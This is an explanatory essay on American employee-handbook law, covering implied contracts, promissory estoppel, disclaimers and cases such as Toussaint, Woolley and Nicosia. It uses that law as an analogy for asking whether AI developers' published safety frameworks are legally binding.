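# Employee Handbook Disclaimers and Implied Contracts as a Guide to the Legal Force of AI Safety Policies

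## Why would a promise in a company policy not be binding?

An employee handbook sets out an employer's workplace rules, benefits and disciplinary procedures. In the United States, its legal force depends mostly on state contract law, which judges have developed case by case. Until about 1980, courts generally treated handbooks as statements of policy that an employer could depart from whenever it liked. Most state courts now accept that a handbook promise, meaning a statement in a manual or policy that limits what the employer may do, can bind the employer. The employer can usually prevent that with a disclaimer, a statement that the document creates no contract.

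Developers of advanced artificial intelligence have more recently begun to publish policies, called safety frameworks, on how they will test for severe risks and respond to what they find. Like an employee handbook, a safety framework is written by one company, and no other party signs it. Whether the handbook cases help in judging its legal force depends first on why a company's written promise might not be binding.

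### At-will employment

American jobs are at-will by default, which means either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Courts presume this when an employee has no written contract and the job has no fixed term (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*, *Monthly Labor Review*).

Employment was not always presumed to be at will. Moreno (2009), in *Toussaint v Blue Cross*, a short history for the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society, writes that courts applying the old English law of master and servant assumed a hiring lasted a year, probably so that landowners could count on their labourers through the harvest. The worker had a year's security but could not leave for better wages, and an employer with good cause could dismiss him in the eleventh month and pay him nothing. American courts relaxed these rules after independence. In 1877 Horace Wood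 wrote in his treatise *Master and Servant* that either party could end the contract at any time unless it provided otherwise. In 1884 a Tennessee court wrote that employers could dismiss workers "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong" (quoted in Yoder 2008, *How Reasonable Is "Reasonable"?*).

Judges defended at-will employment on the ground that workers were as free to quit as employers were to fire them. Critics replied that a penniless immigrant and U.S. Steel did not bargain as equals. Over the twentieth century, legislatures outlawed particular reasons for dismissal. Congress protected union activity in 1935, and in 1964 it banned dismissal because of race, religion, sex or national origin. Courts also added some exceptions. In 1959, a California court ruled for Peter Petermann, a union official the Teamsters had fired the day after he refused to lie to a legislative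 committee.

None of these exceptions requires an employer to have just cause, meaning a good reason such as poor work or misconduct, to dismiss an ordinary employee. Union contracts usually do, and senior staff can sometimes negotiate for it, but the National Conference of State Legislatures notes that American companies typically write individual agreements only for high-level employees. Many other workers have a handbook and no contract. Yoder observes that the handbook is often the main or only place to look for terms of employment in a dispute.

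The at-will rule is a presumption about what the parties meant when they left the length of the job open, so it does not by itself stop a handbook promise from being binding. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), the Supreme Court of Minnesota criticised other courts for turning this presumption into a limit on what the parties could agree to. An employer and an employee can agree on job security without fixing an end date. The difficulty is showing, under contract law, that they did.

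### Two written warnings

Suppose Ruth works as a dispatcher for a freight company, with no written contract and no fixed term. A few months after she starts, the company gives all its employees a handbook that says, "We will give two written warnings before we dismiss anyone for poor work." A year later, a new manager decides that Ruth is too slow and dismisses her the same afternoon without warning. Under the at-will presumption she has no claim, so her case depends on whether the sentence in the handbook gives her one.

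To find a contract, courts traditionally look for an offer, an acceptance and consideration. An offer is a promise that one person communicates to another, definite enough to act on, which becomes a deal if the other person agrees to it. Acceptance is that agreement. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for what it gets, which distinguishes a bargain from a gift.

The contracts scholar Samuel Williston illustrated the difference between a bargain and a gift with a man who tells a tramp that if he walks round the corner to the clothing shop, he can buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The walk takes the tramp some effort, but nobody would mistake it for the price of the coat. It is only how he collects a gift, and courts do not ordinarily enforce promises of gifts.

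For a long time judges tended to treat handbook promises as gifts, like the overcoat. In 1976 the Kansas Supreme Court described a handbook as a company's one-sided statement of policy, for which nobody had bargained and whose benefits were "mere gratuities". *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (Befort, 2017) treats this ruling as typical of the older approach. Employers could also argue that Ruth's wages already pay for her work, so she seems to have given nothing extra for the promise of warnings. She can also quit tomorrow, and it may look odd to hold the company to a commitment when she has made none.

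Most courts that enforce handbook promises answer these objections by treating the promise as part of a unilateral contract, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something, without promising anything in return. For example, if you offer a stranger a hundred dollars to walk across the Brooklyn Bridge, the stranger's walk is both the acceptance and the consideration.

Pettit (2019), in *Modern Unilateral Contracts*, first published in 1983, reviewed American decisions since 1964 and found that courts were increasingly using unilateral contracts, in which only one side makes a promise. They did so especially to hold employers, governments and schools to obligations towards the individuals they dealt with. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had thought such contracts so rare that they belonged in the "freak tent". Pettit also noticed that when judges stop looking for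 a return promise, the argument moves to whether the institution made a promise at all.

In Ruth's case, the sentence about warnings is the offer. She knew of it and kept working although she was free to leave, and her staying is both acceptance and consideration. She did not need to give anything extra. The Minnesota judges reasoned that one performance can be consideration for several promises, so the same day's work can support both the wage and the warnings. They pointed out that courts already enforced handbook terms on bonuses and severance pay on this basis. It also did not matter that the employee could still quit, because contract law does not require the two sides to take on equal obligations.

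Their own case was close to Ruth's. Richard Mettille joined a small-town bank as a loan officer in 1978 under an oral agreement, and later that year the bank handed out a handbook. Its section on discipline called for an oral reprimand for a first offence, a written reprimand for a second, and then another written reprimand with a meeting and possible suspension. The bank would discharge an employee only if their conduct still did not improve. In September 1979 a review found serious defects in 58 loan files, 57 of them Mettille's responsibility, and the bank's president fired him without following any of these steps. A jury awarded him $27,675, the trial judge deducted what he owed the bank on two loans, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota affirmed.

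The handbook's disciplinary steps were definite enough to be an offer, but the court held that its "Job Security" section, which described employment in banking as very stable, was only a general statement of policy. The president testified that he had never intended the handbook to become part of anyone's contract. Under the ordinary rule, though, a contract depends on what the parties outwardly communicate, so his unspoken intention did not matter.

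Ruth may have put the handbook in a drawer unread, which makes it hard to describe her next day at work as accepting an offer. Befort calls the search for acceptance and consideration in these cases "somewhat fictionalized". A few courts have avoided it, most influentially the Michigan Supreme Court in *Toussaint* (1980), which held that announced policies can bind an employer because the employer benefits from the expectations they create.

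### Promissory estoppel

An older case, *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, shows how harsh the bargain requirement can be. In October 1840 an Alabama man wrote to his brother's widow, who lived some sixty miles away, that if she came to him he would give her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved, but after two years he made her leave. A jury awarded her two hundred dollars. The appeal court reversed the award, holding that the promise was a mere gratuity, although the judge who wrote the opinion disagreed with the result. The case is often taught in contracts courses and appears in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, alongside the doctrine that might help the widow today.

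Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise be wronged. Williston coined the name in 1920 for a line of cases in which churches and schools had started building in reliance on pledged gifts. The standard statement is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 90, a court will enforce a promise if the person making it should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or hold back, it does so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise".

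If Ruth turned down a job at a rival firm because her own company promises warnings and the rival does not, she can argue that she relied on the promise. She would not have to show that she accepted the handbook's terms by continuing to work. The argument is much weaker if she never opened the handbook or was not considering another job. Some courts have rejected handbook claims because the employee could not prove that she personally relied on the promise, though others accept reliance by the workforce as a group.

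The remedy may also be smaller. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a distributor wrongly tells a would-be radio dealer that his franchise is approved, and the dealer spends $1,150 getting ready. He recovers the $1,150 but not the profit on the thirty radios he expected to sell. Ruth might likewise recover what she lost by refusing the other job, but not the wages she would have earned had the company kept its word. Befort presents this as the traditional limit. According to a comment to section 90, however, full enforcement is often appropriate.

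### Why employers write handbooks, and why they disclaim them

An employer does not have to make promises like the one to Ruth. Befort lists what it gains by issuing a handbook: staff who know the expected standard of conduct, a single set of easily administered personnel rules, better morale, a good reputation in the community, and a workforce with less reason to form a union. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche*, which reached the Supreme Court of New Jersey in 1985, the trial judge had viewed the company's manual as an attempt to avoid a collective bargaining agreement. A handbook also spares the employer from writing a contract with each employee.

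Several of these gains depend on employees believing what they read. A promise of two warnings improves morale only if people expect the warnings. Employers also want to be able to dismiss someone quickly when they need to, and would rather not have a jury decide whether a manager followed the handbook. Careless drafting can take away that power. Perry (2025), writing for the Association of Legal Administrators, describes a Wisconsin organisation that had its staff sign a statement that they had "read, understood and agreed to abide by" the handbook. When a dismissed worker sued, the signed agreement counted against the employer. The president of Mettille's bank had worked from a model handbook that he picked up at a bankers' seminar, and its annotations included a warning to executives that "your handbook constitutes your 'contract' with your employees".

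Employers use disclaimers to avoid being bound by their handbooks. A disclaimer usually states that nothing in the handbook is a contract and that employment remains at will. Many employers add a reservation of rights, a clause that lets them change or withdraw any policy. If Ruth's company had printed a clear disclaimer on the first page, most courts would hold that it had made no offer, and her claim would probably fail. Befort reports that American employers now include disclaimers almost universally. He thinks this has made handbooks largely unenforceable again, and he regrets it because employers can keep benefiting from promises they have disclaimed.

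### AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea to 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had committed to publishing one, and four more made the same commitment later.

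The policies differ a good deal, but they typically make conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and promises to test for it. If a model comes close to having that capability, the developer will protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and add safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve policies provide for updates, and the companies do make them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026.

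AI safety policies resemble employee handbooks. In both, a company says what it will do if certain things happen, and gains goodwill from this while keeping the power to revise the policy. AI safety policies are also usually assumed not to be legally binding. The Center for AI Safety, in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, calls them "voluntary and unenforceable", which is roughly what most courts thought of handbooks in the 1970s.

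The assumption may still be right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the same number of developers, found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks, but some still lacked numerical thresholds and clear lines of authority. The same kind of vagueness distinguished the bank's remarks on job security from its disciplinary steps. Governments are also creating obligations outside contract law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal duty.

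An employer gives its handbook to a known group of people, whereas a developer publishes its safety framework online for anyone to read, including regulators, investors and rivals. Most of those readers do not work for the company. The developer's own engineers can at least say, as Ruth can, that they read the policy and stayed in their jobs. A member of the public who reads it and feels safer has usually given the company nothing in exchange and changed no plans because of it, so they have very little basis for a claim in contract or promissory estoppel.

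## How did Toussaint and Woolley make handbook promises binding?

In *Toussaint* (1980), the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that an employee could have a claim based on a company's policy without having read it or changed any plans because of it. Five years later, in *Woolley*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey reached almost the same result while keeping closer to ordinary contract law. Both courts later had to work out how far their rulings extended.

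### Toussaint and Ebling

The Michigan decision joined two cases. Charles Toussaint started at Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan in 1967 as an assistant to the company treasurer. He testified that when he asked how secure the job was, the treasurer told him he would be there until the retirement age of 65 "as long as I did my job", and added that he knew of nobody the company had ever discharged. The treasurer also handed him a 260-page manual for supervisors, in which Blue Cross declared a policy of releasing employees "for just cause only". For poor work, supervisors were normally to give a verbal warning, then a written one, then a period of probation before dismissing anyone.

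In 1972 Toussaint's supervisor told him to resign. Blue Cross cited personality conflicts and insubordination at a meeting about his alleged mismanagement of the company's car pool. Toussaint denied all of it. The personnel department, the president and the chairman of the board each reviewed the decision, but Blue Cross skipped some of the steps in the manual. A jury awarded him $72,835.52. An appeal court overturned the award, reasoning that a job of indefinite length is terminable at will even if the employer has agreed to dismiss only for cause.

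Walter Ebling, director of marketing for a division of Masco Corporation, had no manual to rely on. He testified that a Masco officer, while recruiting him, had agreed that Masco would not discharge him if he was "doing the job", and that an executive vice-president would personally review his work before any dismissal. He also had a stock option that he could use only after three years. Masco dismissed him after two, when the option had become much more valuable. It cited faults including poor hiring decisions and giving a customer his secretary's phone number. Ebling said Masco dismissed him to stop him from using the option. The jury awarded him $300,000, and a different panel of the same appeal court upheld the award.

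In *Toussaint v Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), all seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed that Ebling should keep his award, but they split 4–3 over Toussaint. Justice Charles Levin wrote for the majority, which restored Toussaint's verdict, and Justice James Ryan wrote for the three who would have denied him any recovery.

### Levin's reasoning

Like the Minnesota judges three years later, Levin began by treating the at-will rule as a presumption about what the parties meant. He examined the four American cases that Horace Wood had cited for the rule in his 1877 treatise. In the cases where the length of a job came up, the courts had let juries decide it from what the parties said and did. One of the four concerned contractors who carried rations for the army, not employees. Later judges had cited Wood as if he had shown that the parties could not agree to anything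 other than at-will employment.

The law already allowed job security. An employer who hires someone for five years can dismiss them during that time only for good cause, even if the contract doesn't say so, and unions routinely bargain for the same protection. Levin saw no reason why an individual employee with no fixed term could not have it too. If a recruit asks about job security and the employer promises him work for as long as he does the job, that promise can fairly be read as giving up the right to dismiss him without cause. On that ground alone, both men could take their cases to a jury.

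Levin went further, because Toussaint also had the manual. An employer does not have to adopt personnel policies, he wrote, but one that adopts them and makes them known gets "an orderly, cooperative and loyal work force" in return, and its employees get peace of mind and the belief that the company will treat them fairly. Given that exchange, the parties do not have to negotiate over the policies, and their minds "need not meet" on them. It does not matter if an employee knows nothing of the details, or if the employer can change them on its own. It is enough that the employer has chosen, presumably in its own interest, to create an environment in which employees believe that its policies are official and fair and that it applies them to everyone. The employer has then created a situation "instinct with an obligation", a phrase Levin borrowed from *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a 1917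 New York case in which the judges found an unwritten promise in a fashion designer's contract with her agent. He added in a footnote that Toussaint did not have to prove he had relied on the manual.

Under the legitimate-expectations theory, the benefit the employer gets from the whole workforce's trust takes the place of any one employee's acceptance.

Levin's main precedent did not go quite that far. In *Cain v. Allen Electric*, decided in Michigan in 1956, a company had adopted a policy of giving separation pay to staff it let go. An executive named Cain gave two months' notice, and the company dismissed him at once. It then refused him the two months' pay that the policy set for someone with his length of service, calling the policy a gratuitous statement of its intentions. The court disagreed, finding that the policy was an offer that Cain had accepted by staying in his job. Levin used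 the case mainly to ask Ryan why employers should expect staff to rely on a promise of severance pay but not on a promise of job security. He noted that Ryan's opinion gave no explanation.

Chrysler and an association of Detroit employers had filed briefs supporting the two companies. They feared that just-cause rules would make the workforce less productive. Another objection was that large employers could no longer safely issue policy memos. Levin replied that no employer has to promise job security. Blue Cross could have asked recruits to acknowledge that they served at the company's pleasure. A company could also tell its staff that policies might change. They would then have no reason to expect any particular policy to last, but they could expect the company to apply it evenly while it was in force. A company that had announced a policy to improve its employees' attitudes "may not treat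 its promise as illusory".

The employers also lost on the jury's role, which may have mattered more to them in practice than the theory did. Levin let a company set its own standards of work, however strict, and dismiss an employee for breaking a rule it enforced uniformly. But a jury could decide whether the employee had broken the rule and whether that was the company's true reason for the dismissal. If the company enforced the rule selectively, the jury could also decide whether the reason was good enough. Levin decided against telling juries to ask only whether the employer had acted reasonably, because he thought an employee who had obtained a promise of just cause had contracted for more than that.

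### Ryan's dissent

Ryan accepted that employment is typically a unilateral contract, and that an employee need not give anything beyond the work itself in return for a promise of job security. He could therefore vote for Ebling, who had agreed on particular terms with Masco, including a review by a named officer and a chance to correct any problems. The Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society's *Employee Rights and Wrongful Discharge* reports that Ryan thought Toussaint's conversation was much less definite, a reassurance from someone who had never known the company to discharge anybody.

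The remaining evidence was the manual, which did not mention Toussaint, his job or any contract. Neither side had signed it, and it had no space for signatures. Blue Cross regularly added and removed pages without telling employees. Its witnesses testified that the company gave the manual to supervisors to help them manage their subordinates. Toussaint's evidence that it was part of his contract amounted to his testimony that he "felt" it was. Ryan reasoned that a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and a meeting of minds, and that a company could not acquire one with its workforce through "inadvertence and inattention, or by accident". He set aside the severance and pension cases because he thought they depended on promissory estoppel. Toussaint had not argued that theory, and nothing showed that the manual had led him to take the job or stay in it.

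This account of contract law is hard to fault, and Levin barely disputed it. He held instead that mutual agreement was unnecessary. He had better answers on the facts. The disciplinary section applied by its own terms to every employee who had finished probation, and Toussaint said the treasurer had given him the manual while answering his question about job security. The changing pages are more awkward for Levin, because the just-cause promise meant little if Blue Cross could delete the page whenever it liked. He replied that the promise held for as long as the page was there, which left open how easily a company could remove it.

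### Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche

Richard Woolley started work at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Nutley, New Jersey, in November 1969 as head of an engineering section, without a written contract. In December he received and read the company's personnel manual. The company later promoted him twice. In April 1978 he submitted a report on piping problems in one of its buildings. A month later his supervisors asked him to resign, saying that a general manager had lost confidence in him. He refused twice, and the company fired him in July. He died before the Supreme Court of New Jersey heard his case.

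The Woolley judges had only eight pages of the manual, five of them on termination. Hoffmann-La Roche stated a policy of keeping employees who worked "efficiently and effectively", as far as its own requirements allowed. It sorted departures into layoffs, discharges for poor performance, disciplinary discharges, retirements and resignations, with no category for dismissal without a reason. Before discharging someone for poor work, a manager was supposed to consider whether the employee knew specifically what was wrong and had received help and enough time to improve. In Toussaint, Blue Cross had written "for just cause only", but the Woolley judges had to infer the promise from the categories and procedures.

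The lower courts had thrown the claim out under a strict rule from a 1952 case, in which a company officer had promised a man a job for life, even if he became disabled, so that he would play for the company baseball team. The rule required clear proof of a precise agreement, and something of value from the employee besides his work. Chief Justice Robert Wilentz, writing for a unanimous court, thought such caution reasonable when one employee claimed a job for life, but not when a large company had issued a manual to cover its whole workforce. The manual protected employees only from arbitrary dismissal, and the company could still lay people off when business was bad.

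Hoffmann-La Roche argued that the manual merely expressed its "philosophy", a word it had used in the opening lines of the termination section. Wilentz did not accuse the company of bad faith. The evidence suggested that it had almost always followed the manual, giving employees more than it believed the law required, and that it was now defending a principle. But he held that courts should read such a manual according to the employees' reasonable expectations, not the company's private understanding. Almost nobody at the company had an individual contract, so the manual was the most reliable statement of the terms on which people worked there. The company had prepared it with obvious care and called it the Personnel Policy Manual, and Wilentz thought that employees take superiors seriously when they invoke company policy. He was also unpersuaded by the company's power to change the manual,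 since an employer might revise an important document to keep its benefits competitive, and the changes had nearly always favoured the staff.

Under *Woolley*, courts read a handbook in employees' favor. Its termination provisions bind the company unless no one could reasonably have thought that it meant to create legal obligations, even if a lawyer could take the guidelines as advice to managers on what they "should consider". Wilentz noted that any indefiniteness was the employer's own doing.

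Wilentz then fitted the manual into the steps of a unilateral contract, which Levin had not done, and treated continued work as the acceptance. This works for someone who knew about the manual and stayed because of it. Woolley had read it, but there was no proof that he had relied on it in staying. Applied strictly, the analysis might protect an employee who had read the manual but not a colleague who had not. The court therefore presumed reliance. The job-security provisions bound the company from the moment it distributed the manual, and they covered everyone who worked there, including those who started later. Wilentz compared the employees to workers in a unionised plant, who are covered by the collective agreement whether or not they have read it. He kept the vocabulary of offer and acceptance, but in practice he came close to Levin's position.

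The first opinion, in May 1985, would also have stopped the company from arguing that it had had good cause. The judges believed it had admitted skipping its own procedures, and they thought it would be unfair to let it reconstruct what those procedures might have shown when the only man who could answer was dead. Hoffmann-La Roche asked the court to reconsider because it had made that concession only for the sake of argument, to test whether the manual bound it at all. The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed in an October 1985 order and changed its instructions. The company could now try to prove that it had followed the manual's procedures, and only if it succeeded could it try to prove good cause. If it failed, only the damages would remain to be decided, even if it had had a good reason for firing Woolley.

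The opinion ended by advising employers that did not want their manuals to bind them to state "in a very prominent position" that the manual contains no promises. The statement should add that the employer can change wages and conditions without anyone's agreement and keeps the absolute power to fire anyone with or without good cause. Wilentz called this "basic honesty". It also gave every employer in the state an easy way to avoid being bound, though New Jersey judges soon had to decide what counted as prominent, most notably in *Nicosia v. Wakefern* (1994).

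### The ordinary contract route

*Pine River State Bank v. Mettille*, decided between the two in 1983, stayed closer to textbook contract law than either. The Supreme Court of Minnesota required a definite offer, communication of that offer to the employee, and an employee who stayed on. An earlier Minnesota case, *Cederstrand v. Lutheran Brotherhood* (1962), shows what communication meant. The employer had a just-cause clause in its master copy of personnel policies but left it out of the manuals it gave to staff, so the court treated the clause as a guide for supervisors, not an offer to other employees. Blue Cross's witnesses described Toussaint's manual in roughly the same way, so in Minnesota it would have mattered a good deal whether the treasurer really handed it to him.

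The Minnesota Supreme Court also found *Toussaint* of little help, although Richard Mettille and the trial judge had relied on it. As the court read the case, Toussaint and Ebling had received explicit assurances when they were hired, so they had negotiated for just cause. This reading relies on the narrower ground in *Toussaint* and leaves out its legitimate-expectations theory.

The courts in *Pine River* and *Woolley* took similar approaches to compensating employees when an employer broke its own disciplinary procedures. In *Pine River*, the bank argued that it should not owe Mettille wages up to the date of the trial, since it could have dismissed him properly after following its disciplinary steps. The court answered that nothing showed he would have failed to improve after a warning, and that without some such protection the procedures would be "virtually meaningless".

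If Ruth, the dispatcher whose handbook promised two warnings, had never read it, courts would treat her claim differently in each state. In Michigan in 1980, her failure to read it would not have mattered. In New Jersey, the court would presume that she relied on it. In Minnesota, giving her the handbook was enough to communicate its promise, but the court described acceptance as staying on "with knowledge of new or changed conditions", so the company's lawyers would certainly ask her what she knew.

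The Minnesota approach has lasted. In 2021, the state's highest court used *Pine River* to decide that a detailed policy on paying out unused leave could be a contract, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Minnesota Supreme Court Rules That Handbook Policies Can Be Contractual Notwithstanding Disclaimer*.

### How Michigan and New Jersey drew limits

*Toussaint* brought a wave of lawsuits. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, called the decision as "revolutionary" as any in the state's legal history. In his essay *Toussaint v Blue Cross*, Moreno quotes one commentator on the "certain amount of chaos" that followed in the Michigan courts, and a critic who thought the federal courts had waged a "guerilla war" against the ruling. He also cites two economists who estimated that the Michigan doctrines raised unemployment by 0.8 to 1.6 percent, with young, female and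 low-skilled workers losing most. Job losses were especially unwelcome in Michigan, where the unemployment rate had approached 17 percent in 1982.

The Michigan Supreme Court began to retreat from *Toussaint* in 1991. Riley (1991), in *Rowe v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, described *Toussaint* as part of a "nationwide experiment" and called its theory troubling. Rowe, who sold goods for the retailer, had testified to an assurance much like Toussaint's, "as long as I sold, I would have a job". The court held that this was not enough. Hopeful new employees often hear a friendly remark as a commitment, and such remarks are hard to verify years later. An oral promise of job security therefore had to be "clear and unequivocal" to overcome the at-will presumption. A separate opinion in *Rowe* objected that the lead opinion had conflated claims of an express promise, based on what a manager said to Rowe,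 with claims of an implied promise, based on written policies.

Two years later, in *Rood v. General Dynamics Corp*, the court explained that *Toussaint* had created two separate theories (Cavanagh, 1993). The first is ordinary contract, which requires both sides to agree, judged by what a reasonable person would have understood from their words and conduct. The second is legitimate expectations, which depends on public policy and operates outside normal contract principles. Ryan had said in 1980 that Levin's theory was not contract law, and the court now agreed. But it kept the theory, and Michigan courts still list it as a separate way to overcome the at-will presumption.

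*Rood* also decided a second case, which shows how much narrower the contract theory had become. Joseph Schippers, a truck driver, had given up his seniority among seven drivers to become the only driver at another division of his company. Before moving, he asked his new managers about job security. One told him that "unless something was really wrong" he would be there until retirement, and another that he would be the driver as long as the division had a truck. After an accident in 1987, the company that leased out the truck refused to let him drive it, and his employer dismissed him. Cavanagh held that no reasonable jury could find a promise of just cause. The managers had been answering Schippers's worry that the division would stop running its own truck, whereas Toussaint had asked about being discharged. Schippers's handbook mentioned fairness and harmony, which an employer can offer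 while keeping employment at will, and it ended with a disclaimer. The division had an informal rule against dismissing people without "good reason", but there was no evidence that Schippers had known of it.

Richard Rood, a plant physician at a Detroit tank factory, did better. General Dynamics bought the factory in 1982 and told him near the end of 1984 that it had decided to replace him. His supervisors had earlier said his job was secure and called him "a key player", but the court sent his claim to a jury because it found the company's written policy statements clear and definite enough. Under *Rood*, a judge first asks what, if anything, the employer promised, and then whether that promise could reasonably lead employees to expect dismissal only for just cause. An employee still does not have to prove a bargain, but must now show more than a pleasant atmosphere.

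Later Michigan cases depend on small differences of wording. According to a dissent by the appeals judge Bandstra (1999), the employee in *Barber v. SMH* (1993) said his company had promised not to dismiss him while he was "profitable and doing the job". The court rejected his claim, although Ebling had won $300,000 on nearly the same phrase. In a later order, the Michigan Supreme Court let a claim go forward where a manager had said that the employee "was not to be terminated other than for a proper cause". The manager's statement is about the grounds for dismissal, and an employer would find it hard to explain as encouragement.

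New Jersey changed its rule much less. In *Witkowski v. Thomas J. Lipton* (1994), decided alongside *Nicosia*, the court kept the employees' reasonable expectations as the test. It said judges should look mainly at how definite and comprehensive the termination policies are, and at the context in which the employer prepared and distributed the manual. A short booklet with a few reassuring words about job security would not meet that test. Lipton's manual was detailed enough for Witkowski's claim to survive.

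An employee like Ruth has to show different things under each theory. The last row includes promissory estoppel, which does not require a bargain, for comparison.

| Theory | Knowledge of the promise | Reliance on it | Continued work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral contract (*Pine River*, 1983) | Yes. The employer must have communicated a definite offer, and the employee stays on knowing of it | No separate proof | Yes, as both acceptance and consideration |
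| Unilateral contract with presumed reliance (*Woolley*, 1985) | No, once the employer has distributed the manual | The court presumes it | Yes, but the employee need not have stayed because of the manual |
| Legitimate expectations (*Toussaint*, 1980, narrowed by *Rood*, 1993) | Not of the details, though the employer must have made its policies known to staff | No | Not as an acceptance. The employer's benefit from a loyal workforce is enough |
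| Promissory estoppel | Yes, in most cases | Yes, and some courts require proof that this employee relied | Not required. Turning down another job could be enough |

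## What must a disclaimer look like and say?

In *Woolley*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey told employers that they could keep a manual from binding them by putting "an appropriate statement" in "a very prominent position". A disclaimer must therefore be both conspicuous and clear. Whether a reader will notice it depends on the page, the heading, the type, and whether the employer gave staff that page at all. The wording must tell an ordinary employee that the company can dismiss her at any time without a good reason. New Jersey Courts' *Personnel Manual Creating a Contract* (1997), a set of model jury instructions, lists the same two elements. In New Jersey, a judge always decides whether a disclaimer is conspicuous, but a jury may have to decide whether its wording is clear.

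### Nicosia v. Wakefern

Wakefern Food Corporation fired Anthony Nicosia after eighteen and a half years, during which he had risen to warehouse shift supervisor. Someone had stolen merchandise from the warehouse at least twice. Wakefern accused Nicosia of failing to store the merchandise safely and of not following procedure after he discovered the thefts, though not of stealing it himself. He said he had reported both thefts.

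Nicosia had an eleven-page document called "Wakefern Disciplinary Procedures". It required Wakefern to complete three steps (counseling, a caution and a final warning) "in order to discharge for cause", except for listed offenses such as theft or falsifying records. The eleven pages came from a 160-page loose-leaf manual that Nicosia said he had never seen. The disclaimer was on the manual's first page and did not appear in the eleven pages. After Wakefern fired Nicosia, a jury found that it had broken a contract contained in the eleven pages.

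The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Nicosia v. Wakefern Food Corp* (1994), but it disagreed with the jury about which text formed the contract. An employee cannot rely on the helpful pages of a manual and ignore the others, so Nicosia had to accept the whole manual, including a disclaimer he had never read. *Woolley* had used the same rule to protect employees who never opened the manual, but it can also favor the employer. The rule is hard on someone in Nicosia's position, because a good disclaimer would have defeated his claim even if nobody had shown it to him.

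Wakefern's disclaimer was inadequate. It described the manual's terms as "not contractual" and "subject to change and interpretation at the sole discretion of the Company", without notice or "consideration" to any employee. The judges called this "confusing legalese". An employee who does not know contract law may well read "consideration" as thoughtfulness. Even "not contractual" is unclear, since an at-will employee does have a contract, which either side can end at any time.

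The worse fault was that Wakefern had not mentioned dismissal. It had kept the power to change its disciplinary steps but had not changed them. The court did not expect an employee to work out from this that Wakefern could ignore the steps while they were still in the manual. The court cited an article by Michael Chagares, who advised employers to state that either side can end the job at will, with or without cause, and without prior notice.

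The disclaimer was also hard to notice, despite being in the first paragraph of the first page. Wakefern had put it under the heading "Introduction" in ordinary type, with no capitals, underlining or highlighting. The judges borrowed a definition from commercial law, under which a term is conspicuous if a reasonable person "ought to have noticed it". Bold type, capitals, italics, underlining, a different color or a border could each help, but the judges did not require any particular one.

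### A coal mine and a nursing home in Wyoming

The New Jersey judges relied partly on a Wyoming case, *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing, Inc.* (1991). Craig McDonald worked at Mobil's Caballo Rojo mine, where the employee handbook opened with a letter headed "WELCOME" from the mine manager. In the second paragraph, the manager called the handbook a guide and said it was not "an employment contract". He then said that Mobil intended to continue its policies and benefits, and he urged employees to keep the handbook somewhere safe.

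The Wyoming Supreme Court held that a disclaimer must be conspicuous to be effective against an employee, and that Mobil's was not. It was not set off by a border, capitals or larger print, and it was part of a general greeting. It was also unclear, because Mobil had not explained that it did not consider itself bound, and McDonald could reasonably have inferred from the rest of the letter that it did.

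McDonald had also signed a much plainer job application. It had an instruction in capitals to read carefully, followed by a statement that employment was "terminable at the will of either party". The court found this inconspicuous too, although the reasons it gave concerned the welcome letter. That part of the ruling is hard to defend, because McDonald had signed the form and the clause dealt directly with how his job could end. The case went back to the trial court to decide whether the handbook and Mobil's dealings with McDonald had changed the terms of his employment.

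Two years later, the same court rejected a disclaimer that had its own heading. Marie Sanchez worked at a nursing home run by Life Care Centers of America. In July 1990 she called in to say she was too tired to work the next day. Her employer told her to "forget coming in" and took her off the schedule. Her handbook had a section called "Handbook Disclaimer", in which Life Care reserved "all the customary rights of management", including the right to terminate staff and to cancel policies without notice. Life Care stated in the last sentence that the handbook was not a contract and contained no promises or guarantees.

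In *Sanchez v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc* (1993), three of the five justices thought the handbook's disclaimer was neither conspicuous nor clear. Life Care did not put the operative words in bold, and placed them in the introductory paragraphs. It opened the disclaimer by describing the guidelines as being for the "mutual benefit" of the home and its staff, and never stated that it could fire people without cause. The rest of the handbook, which listed thirty-nine examples of misconduct and four steps of discipline, implied that it could not. A lawyer could probably have told Sanchez that she had no protection, but the majority wrote that "an employee should not have to hire a lawyer to learn that".

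Justice Cardine, dissenting, accused his colleagues of holding employers to a "secret concept" of an adequate disclaimer. "Why don't we just tell litigants what is 'right?'" he asked. He feared that employers would stop issuing handbooks and employees would lose useful information, including about safety.

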